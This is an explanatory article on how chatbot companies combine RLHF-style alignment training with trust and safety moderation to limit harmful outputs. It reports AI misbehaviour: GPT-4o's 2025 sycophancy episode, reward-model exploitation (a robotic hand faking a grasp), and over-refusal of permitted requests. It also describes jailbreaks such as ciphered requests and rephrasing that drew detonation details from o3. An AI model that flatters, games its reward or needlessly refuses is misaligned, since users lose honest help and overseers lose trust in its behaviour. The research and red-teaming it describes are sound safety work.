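# Combining Alignment Training with Trust and Safety Practice to Limit Harmful AI Outputs

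## Harmful outputs and the two kinds of safety work

Companies that offer chatbots built on language models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use two kinds of safety work to try to keep the chatbots from producing text that hurts people. One is alignment training, which trains the model so that it tends to answer some requests and decline others. The companies also police the service around the model with written rules, automated detection, human reviewers and account closures, which the internet industry calls trust and safety. Trust and safety is the older of the two and came out of online marketplaces and social media, while alignment training came out of machine learning research.

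A language model is a program that splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. It picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that nothing in this procedure checks whether the output is useful, correct or harmful.

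### What pretraining leaves a model able to say

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts a very large body of text well. Much of the text is scraped from the open web, and it often amounts to hundreds of terabytes, so even the developer doesn't fully know what is in it. A collection that size will include both pharmacology textbooks and forum posts by people planning to hurt themselves. A model that predicts all of it well can continue any of it, and what it writes depends mostly on the prompt, the text the user types in.

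Deleting harmful text before training has drawbacks, which Ji and colleagues describe. In one experiment, filtering the data made a model less likely to generate harmful text, but the filtered versions did consistently worse on standard benchmarks. Keyword filters have also removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups. And a lot of harm depends on context. A paragraph on the signs of overdose belongs in a nursing manual, and a model without it would be worse at helping in an emergency. So developers mostly leave the knowledge in and try to control what the model does with it afterwards.

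### Kinds of harm

Ji and colleagues sort harmful outputs into three groups. A model can state falsehoods that people act on, such as bad medical advice or a false claim about a political candidate. It can produce biased or abusive text, which does damage even if nothing in it is false. It can also help malicious people hack, run scams, spread disinformation or, in the worst case, make a bomb or a biological weapon.

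A fourth kind of harm, to the user, has become much harder to ignore since 2023. Ji and colleagues don't give it a separate group, but they note that false health advice can put the user at risk and that toxic text may be especially bad for children and other vulnerable groups. Text can also harm users when it is neither false nor toxic, and when they don't wish anyone else ill. By November 2025, parents were suing over teenagers who had died by suicide after talking with AI companions, and Congress was holding hearings on a Meta policy that had let chatbots have romantic or sexualized conversations with children. Vykhrest (2025) recounts both in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*.

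Any chatbot with many users will be asked how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A nurse might ask before a shift, a parent might ask because a toddler has been in the medicine cupboard, and a person at risk of suicide might ask in exactly the same words. The harmful output for the parent is a wrong answer, especially a falsely reassuring one, but for the person at risk it may be a correct answer. A correct answer could also help a malicious user, such as a poisoner. Refusing everyone, though seemingly cautious, would leave the parent searching elsewhere when minutes may count.

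Judging whether an output is harmful requires knowing something about who is asking and why, as well as reading the output, and a one-sentence chat message contains very little of that information.

### Where the two traditions came from

"Alignment" often refers to the whole research problem of making AI systems behave in line with human values or intentions. Alignment training is the narrower practice of training a model after pretraining to change what it tends to say or refuse. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

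Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea of learning from human feedback to revealed preference theory in economics, which says that people's choices reveal what they want. They credit a 2017 paper by Christiano and co-authors with popularizing the method in its present form. Machine learning researchers design and run the training, and hired contractors supply most of the judgments. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for an influential project published in 2022. Roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, roughly half were between 25 and 34, and the company selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers.

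Trust and safety has no single agreed definition. The most useful one comes from a glossary published in 2023 by the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, a consortium of online services. It defines trust and safety as the field and practices that digital services use "to manage content- and conduct- related risks to users and others", as reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *Current State of Trust and Safety* (2023). The definition also includes countering abuse with technology, advocating for users' rights and protecting brand safety, so part of the job is protecting the company's reputation. In *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan explain that they built the glossary to record how practitioners use their terms rather than how anyone thinks the terms should be used.

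Trust and safety work began before it had that name. Fraud and spam reached online shopping and email almost at once, and at first network administrators or volunteers dealt with them. Almost no technology company had a dedicated team before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from TSPA, the field's professional association. The auction site eBay was an early adopter of the term, which emerged between 1999 and 2010 according to TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*. At eBay, "trust" meant buyers' confidence that a seller was reliable, as the Partnership's director, David Sullivan, recalls in an interview with Tews (2026), *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*. From about 2004, the growth of social media led companies to write and enforce content policies centrally and to increasingly automate enforcement. They kept most of the details confidential,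 partly to avoid informing the people they were trying to stop.

Badiei and colleagues mention that the staff include lawyers, engineers, social workers, former police and government officials, and people from customer service. AI companies have built similar teams. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering.

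Chatbots fit this tradition a little awkwardly because the company's own product writes the risky material, whereas a social network hosts material from its users. The Partnership's framework has since become an international standard, ISO/IEC's *The safe framework* (2025). Its definitions count AI-generated text as "content", but it covers the risks of user-generated content and conduct and leaves the risks of artificial intelligence to other standards. It is therefore unclear which standard covers a harmful answer from a chatbot.

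### One question, from account to enforcement

When someone asks a hosted chatbot (one that runs on the company's own servers) the painkiller question, seven safety steps can apply. One comes from alignment training and the other six from trust and safety.

The first is the account, which may hold a little information about the user (on ChatGPT, for example, a parent can link their account to a teenager's). It also lets the company warn the user later, or restrict or close the account. Social networks use accounts in the same way.

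Next, a classifier, which is a model that scores text for a given kind of harm, checks the input. If the score is high enough, the company can show a warning or a refusal instead of an answer. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists other tools, including blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Ji and colleagues note that AI developers adapted many of these filters from social media moderation. The painkiller question would probably pass, because it is short and polite and plenty of people have a good reason to ask it.

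Alignment training then shapes the answer the model writes. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's aim of training its models to refuse requests for instructions that could meaningfully enable violence, while still allowing neutral questions about the subject, if necessary by leaving out operational detail. When a user seems to be in distress, the model is meant to avoid facilitating harm, calm the situation and point the person to real-world support. A model trained this way might answer the painkiller question with general safety information, a poison-control or emergency number, and a question about what has happened, which may not be enough for the nurse.

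Another classifier can then check the output before the user sees it and hold it back. Developers build such classifiers from examples that people have labelled as harmful, and Ji and colleagues report that this labelling often harms the workers' mental health.

The input check, the model and the output check all act before the user reads any of the reply, whereas social media companies mostly moderate posts after they go up. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, adds that moderation is also harder to see in a chatbot. People can tell when a platform removes a post, but a chatbot usually replies with something and may not give a reason even when it declines. A user who gets a vague answer may therefore never learn that a rule made it vague. Social platforms also rely on bystanders to report abuse, but a chat usually has only one human in it, so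 nobody else can report a problem unless the user shares the conversation.

The service also keeps a log of users' messages. OpenAI looks beyond single messages because one may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. For the painkiller question, the log is probably the best available evidence of who is asking. A month of questions about ward rotas and drug charts would suggest that the user works in a hospital, whereas a week of messages about feeling like a burden would suggest that they may be at risk of suicide. The log doesn't help if the account is new and has no history.

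If the automated systems flag the conversation, trained staff review it in context. They can find a violation, escalate the case for closer examination, or dismiss it as low risk. OpenAI says it uses people at this point because automated systems can pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance.

The last step is enforcement, in which the company can warn the user or restrict or close the account, and the user can appeal. Warnings and blocked replies are the usual responses; bans for egregious behaviour happen only "in a very limited set of circumstances", according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. When a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators also try to identify who is behind serious misuse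 and help improve its defences against it.

These measures suit people who misuse the service but are poorly suited to the person at risk, since closing the account would also take away the crisis numbers. OpenAI has other responses for such cases. In rare cases, it may notify parents when its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager with a linked account. In April 2026, it also announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

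Alignment training changes the model itself, while trust and safety work leaves the model unchanged and controls its inputs, its outputs and who may use it. A model with alignment training would still decline some requests if a company switched off every filter, and the filters would still catch some harmful outputs if the company replaced it with a model that had no such training.

### Early statements that no single method is enough

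By 2023, researchers were saying that neither kind of safety work was enough on its own. Ji and colleagues reviewed four types of technique (editing the pretraining data, fine-tuning on chosen examples, RLHF and related methods, and filtering prompts and outputs) and concluded that "none are perfect". Companies already used these techniques together, along with content policies. How well they worked depended a good deal on how determined the user was. The primer compared the available tools to sledgehammers rather than scalpels. A company that tries to stop a model from writing violent content may find that the model can no longer summarize an R-rated film.

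Casper and colleagues, who work in machine learning, reached a similar view. They argued that RLHF is not a complete framework for building safe AI and called for "a multi-layered approach" with several redundant safeguards, so that one could catch what another missed. Most of the extra layers they proposed were technical, but they also proposed auditing and disclosure standards for the companies. Ji and colleagues discussed moderation more, covering automated flagging, human moderators and user reports. Neither work quantified how much protection a combination gives, and Ji and colleagues complained that outsiders had very little information for working this out.

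The people who build these layers still tend to work separately, despite agreement that the layers belong together. Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok and later led trust and safety at the games company Rockstar, wrote in November 2025 that the two communities' conversations "often happen in parallel". She argues that trust and safety staff had spent two decades learning lessons that AI companies were about to relearn with worse consequences: that safety is a social problem as well as a technical one, that building it in from the start is better than adding it later, and that companies should disclose failures before someone leaks them. She also wants companies to prepare for unforeseen harms and to involve the people most likely to suffer them. She acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic already have experts from outside fields on their safety teams. Her essay is a practitioner's argument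 for her own field and doesn't measure the effects of the separation.

The World Economic Forum's Callegari had made much the same complaint after a 2024 industry conference, in *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety*, and gave a more concrete example. An AI team assembling a training dataset may find illegal material and not know the procedures that trust and safety teams have long had for handling it. Callegari also cautions that not every lesson from trust and safety will apply to AI. She quotes the AI specialist Henry Ajder, who thinks the lessons that do apply could spare AI developers some of the basic mistakes that social media companies made.

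## How feedback training shapes what a model will say

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. Given the painkiller question, it might write a good answer, but it might also write five more questions, since web pages often list questions together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to behave like an assistant. The resulting model was called InstructGPT, and most of the later methods below keep its basic training method and change one part.

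### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward model

OpenAI first collected about 13,000 prompts, some from users of an earlier version and some written by contractors. The contractors then wrote demonstrations, which were the answers they would want an assistant to give, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, as in pretraining. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, gives the model the format and manner of an assistant.

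Good demonstrations take a long time to write, and picking the better of two answers is usually easier than writing one. So the contractors next ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. For the painkiller question, one answer might give only the maximum daily dose, while another might also give the signs of an overdose and an emergency number. A contractor can rank the second answer higher without explaining why.

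OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The scores have to predict the raters' choices through a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If A and B have the same score, the probability that a rater prefers A is 0.5. If A scores 2 points more than B, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88, so roughly seven raters in eight should prefer A. A gap of 4 gives about 0.98. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, and a score of 7 is meaningful only when compared with another answer's score.

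Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and changes the parameters to reduce it. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training corrects confident mistakes the most.

### What reinforcement learning maximizes

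In the last step the language model practises. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this, and nobody had to label anything, because the reward model stood in for the raters. In its usual form, the training maximizes

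average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this step. The first term favours answers the reward model scores highly.

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how probable the new model's answers are now with how probable they were at the start. It is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the answers the new model writes. If each of those answers has become 20 times likelier, the divergence is about 3. The number β, which the developer picks, sets the size of the penalty for each unit of drift. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, trained on fairly ordinary answers. A language model that drifts a long way can write strange text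 that scores well but that no rater would like.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even those of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The effect on harm was much smaller. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, and it did no better on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues note that the preferences used in training were mostly those of their contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" in any broader sense.

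### Putting harmlessness into the comparisons

Neither formula has a term for harm. If the raters like complete answers, the reward model will give a complete bomb recipe a high score. A developer who wants a harmless model therefore has to show raters some harmful requests and have them mark down the answers that comply.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic by collecting two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any task they liked and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmlessness set, they attacked the model (red-teaming), trying to get it to use abusive language or help plan something like a bank robbery. They then picked the more harmful answer, so that the reward model could learn to score it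 lower. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and later rounds added 74,000 and 2,000, respectively.

The two goals conflicted strongly. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, because the more helpful answer to a harmful request is usually also the more harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets learned to tell the two situations apart, and larger models did this better. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant very helpful and much less harmful than one trained on helpfulness alone. The training lowered small models' scores on standard language benchmarks, but not those of larger models. The drift penalty had little effect because β was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed under 100, which made the penalty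 less than a tenth of a point.

Earlier versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the data. A reply like "I can't answer that" earns a very good harmlessness score, and a model learns to give it far more easily than it learns to be useful. Because the crowdworkers had always picked the worse answer, the comparisons showed a lot about what to avoid but very little about how to respond well to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. The researchers wanted a model that could act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what was wrong with a request and perhaps talking the user out of it. For someone at risk who asks about painkillers, that would be much better than a flat refusal.

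### A separate cost for harm

When one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, the balance between them depends on how much data of each kind the developer uses. The developer can't directly train for the most helpful model whose harmfulness stays under some limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) made this possible by scoring helpfulness and harmfulness separately.

In one study, crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, so the rater doesn't have to decide which matters more. This made the task easier. Raters agreed about 62% of the time on a single overall ranking, but 69% of the time on helpfulness and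 67% on safety when they judged the two separately.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R, in the usual way. The harmlessness data train a cost model, C, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. The safe and unsafe marks give the cost model a zero point, so that harmful answers should get a cost above zero and harmless ones a cost below it. With a zero point, the developer can set a limit:

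maximize the average of R, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0

The number d is a margin that the developer chooses. A larger d forces the average cost further below zero.

To train a model under this limit, Dai and colleagues used a standard technique from optimization, the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable price, λ:

minimize over the model, and maximize over λ ≥ 0: −(average of R) + λ · [(average of C) + d]

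While the average harm score is over the limit, λ rises and the training puts more weight on reducing harm. Once the average is under the limit, λ falls and the training goes back to improving helpfulness. The researchers also tried seven fixed values of λ from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high values sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than adjusting λ during training.

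Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and from the second round on they red-teamed the model themselves to find new prompts. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original. The fall is very large, but the high starting rate left a lot of room for easy improvement. Some of the evaluation prompts also came from the same red-teaming rounds as the training prompts, so they were probably easier than a new attacker's prompts would be. The method covered only single questions, without follow-up. Dai and colleagues thought that a model trained this way should also have checks before and after it.

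### When safe answers offset a harmful one

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a model's answers. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every answer, but they found that hard to do with reinforcement learning.

Suppose training requires a model's average harm score to be no higher than zero, where a positive score means a harmful answer. A model that scores −3, −3 and +5 on three prompts averages about −0.33, so it meets the limit even though one answer in three is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". It can make a model both too cautious and more harmful, because excessive caution on some prompts offsets harmful answers to others.

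Peng and colleagues showed the problem by starting from a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit didn't make it any safer, because the penalty doesn't push the average cost lower once it is under the limit.

Their remedy is to replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is. The three costs become 0, 0 and 5, the average rises to about 1.67, and only fixing the harmful answer can bring it down to zero. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch of answers into safe and unsafe. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus a penalty for harm. The weight of this penalty can only increase during training, until it reaches a cap.

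On Alpaca-7B, the open-source Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit, but about 9% of its answers had a cost above zero. The new method reduced this share to about 4%. On Llama 3.2-3B, a newer small model, the share fell from about 23% to about 9%. The same cost model was used for both training and evaluation, which makes these results look better than they are. GPT-4, judging answers to a mostly different set of prompts, rated 72% of the new Alpaca model's answers safe, against 51% for Safe RLHF. The new method therefore seems to work, but more than a quarter of its answers were still unsafe by GPT-4's stricter standard.

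Researchers are still trying to improve the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2025 version that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

### From raters' preferences to written rules

All of these methods rely on people's judgements of what is harmful, which can have unintended effects. When OpenAI had annotators rank replies to requests about self-harm, some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report this case in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* and add that fixing such problems often means relabelling the data or collecting more. From 2022 onwards, developers increasingly wrote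 down the behaviour they wanted and used language models to apply those written descriptions.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model at Anthropic using roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it harmful requests, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model complied and named an app. The researchers then prompted it to criticize its answer against a principle and rewrite it accordingly. The new answer advised against the break-in because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. After several rounds with randomly chosen principles, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final rewrites.

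The second stage was RLHF, except that a language model replaced the human raters for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and the language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. People still judged helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human judgements of harm. It also explained its objections instead of avoiding the question. Part of its lead may come from the test, in which crowdworkers were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The raters whose judgements trained the older assistants had rewarded evasive answers.

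A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Mu and colleagues wanted tighter control, so their rule-based rewards break a policy down into small yes-or-no statements about an answer: it contains a short apology, it criticizes the user, it provides at least part of what the user asked for. A language model grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. Different rules apply to different requests. Some requests call for a plain refusal, others call for full compliance, and a request for methods of self-harm calls for a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's state of mind.

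During reinforcement learning, the grader's estimates go straight into the reward:

total reward = R(helpful) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

R(helpful) is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. The researchers used artificial examples to set the weights so that a perfect refusal scores higher than a preachy one, which scores higher than a harmful answer. Setting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because each type of request has only about twenty weights. The researchers needed people to label only 518 answers, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

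Human evaluators compared three large models:

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Permitted requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness plus human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the two percentages and drops when either is low. The model trained with rules has the higher F1 because the model trained on human labels refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. An earlier version of the human-label model refused all of those requests because its training data contained too few examples of bad refusals, and so it got a perfect safety score. F1 gives needless refusals and harmful answers equal weight, but a company might not. On unsafe prompts from a public collection of real conversations, the model trained with rules produced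 disallowed content about 4% of the time, against 0.2% for the one trained on human labels. For requests about weapons, many people would accept the extra refusals in exchange for the lower rate.

In both of these methods the rules affect the scores, but the model has to infer the rules from what scored well. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the text of the rules to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI first trained such a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then put the relevant safety policy into the prompt, had the model reason about the policy and answer, and deleted the policy from the record. Fine-tuning on these records taught the model to recall the policy and reason about it when it was not in the prompt. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had access to the policies.

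OpenAI's example is a user who asks, in a simple cipher, for a payment method that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the request, identifies the cipher as a trick, checks the policy on wrongdoing and refuses. According to OpenAI, o1 was better than the earlier GPT-4o at both resisting malicious prompts and answering harmless ones, so it didn't improve simply by refusing more. OpenAI's internal policies weren't available to other researchers, but *STAR-1* (2025) adapted the method using about a thousand training examples and policies that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had published.

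### Rewarding a safe partial answer

Even o1 and its successor o3 had learned mainly when to comply and when to refuse, which depends on guessing what the user intends. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (August 2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues showed how badly this guess could fail. They asked o3 for the electrical details needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 gave a full answer with specifications when the request was phrased like an engineering exercise, but refused in one line when a slightly blunter version asked for the same information.

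Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user. In the fine-tuning stage, the model learns three kinds of response. It can answer in full, give general guidance without the operational detail, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

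The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for borderline cases. An answer can score as helpful by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests, for example by suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

Suppose the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. A complete but dangerous answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous part might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. If the two scores were added instead, the dangerous answer would get 1, nearly as much as the flat refusal's 1.1. However, multiplying gives a bomb recipe no lower a reward than a blank page, since both get 0.

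To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts (those that seem legitimate but could lead to harm if the answer is detailed enough). It was about as safe as the other version on harmless and malicious prompts, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that difference comes from the scoring method, in which a flat refusal gets 1 and an answer with general safety advice gets 2.

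In a fairer test, outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts, though those two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful, too. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of them could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

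Anthropic was moving in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues note that its training for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, favored the more helpful of the responses that complied with policy. In later academic work, *ALTSTEER* (2026) has the model refuse the same requests but tries to turn those refusals into explanations with constructive alternatives.

By autumn 2026, safe completion had become OpenAI's main measure for this part of its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports how often the model's responses and actions stay within policy in conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. Some of these tests are conversations about self-harm or violence in which the danger isn't clear from any single message. OpenAI runs the tests with the surrounding filters switched off to isolate the model's own behavior. Astra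 matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all the safety categories and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow its stricter rules for users under 18, which cover subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

OpenAI put much of its effort into making the training hold up against attempts to get around it. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

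## Where feedback training falls short

Determined users can still get past trained refusals, and people who download a model can weaken its refusals with further training, as Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) point out in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*. Feedback training can also fail people who aren't trying to get past refusals. A company may take longer to notice those failures because the conversations look like ordinary use.

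### Problems at each stage of training

Casper and colleagues listed 23 problems with RLHF in 2023. They called 13 of them tractable, meaning that developers could address them by doing RLHF better. They called the other 10 fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need a method that is no longer RLHF. They admit that the line between the two is soft. For fundamental problems, they advise developers either to avoid RLHF or to compensate with other safety measures.

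| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative, prejudiced or malicious raters; careless mistakes; raters who lack information; badly chosen examples | Answers too hard for people to judge; answers that mislead raters; the cost of good feedback; the choice between detailed feedback and quick feedback |
| Reward model | The difficulty and expense of checking it | One person's values don't fit into a score; a whole society's fit even less well; wrong lessons from correct ratings; models that exploit errors in the score |
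| Training the language model | Unstable training; weakness against attackers; biases left over from pretraining; less varied answers; two problems that come from training it alongside a reward model | Bad behaviour in new situations even after correct rewards; an incentive to gain power or influence |

Many problems with human feedback arise because raters fail to notice a model's mistakes. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half the critical errors. In another, researchers used feedback to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image, so the hand learned to move in front of the object, which looked the same as reaching for it.

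Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is. Suppose answer A is always worth 1 to a rater. Answer B is worth 10, but raters recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise score it 0. B's average score is 4, but raters prefer A 60% of the time, so training favours A. When someone asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous, a reply that also asks what has happened may be like B. Most raters would find the added question unnecessary, but for a few users it could matter more than the rest of the answer.

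The reward model then has to turn all these judgements into one number. In three projects that Casper and colleagues reviewed, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. Standard methods treat the disagreement as noise, so the reward model follows the majority's view. The reward model can also learn to reward the wrong thing when the ratings are correct. If correct answers usually sound confident, for example, it may learn to reward confidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise notes that these methods often learn what correlates with people's approval instead of what causes it.

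Developers have since made the most progress on the cost and consistency of feedback. Rule-based rewards need far fewer human labels, and scoring helpfulness and harm separately makes raters more consistent. Models have also become better at resisting attacks. The fundamental problems with the reward model have changed less. Written rules replace the raters' majority view with the views of whoever writes the rules, and a language model that grades answers can still make mistakes that the model being trained can exploit. Grading also can't supply facts about the user that are missing from the conversation.

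### When the reward is approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Training on approval risks encouraging this, since people often like to hear that they are right. Casper and colleagues note that RLHF can sometimes amplify sycophancy, although it also appears in models that have only been pretrained. As of 2023, it was unclear how much of it RLHF causes.

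OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

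OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

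Training can start to produce flattery even if nobody has decided that flattery is good. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1 and a flattering answer 0, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If the two signals have equal weight, the frank answer totals 1.4 and the flattering answer 0.8. If the ratings count three times as much, the totals become 2.2 and 2.4, so training favors the flattering answer.

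Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations focused on malicious users but also covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

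By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures, and the update had trained the model partly to earn them. So the behaviour that the new reward encouraged was likely to score well on the test. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that when approval is both the training signal and the test, the two tend to fail together. The testers' impressions were useful because they didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

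This all comes from OpenAI's own account, which doesn't measure how sycophantic the model became or how much each change contributed. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o didn't solve everything. In *Optimizing ChatGPT*, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

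### Long conversations and *Raine v. OpenAI*

A rater can compare two short answers in a minute or so, but might need an hour to read a conversation with two hundred messages. So developers with limited budgets must choose between collecting many ratings and covering long conversations well. Casper and colleagues called this trade-off fundamental and expected it to make RLHF less effective in long conversations.

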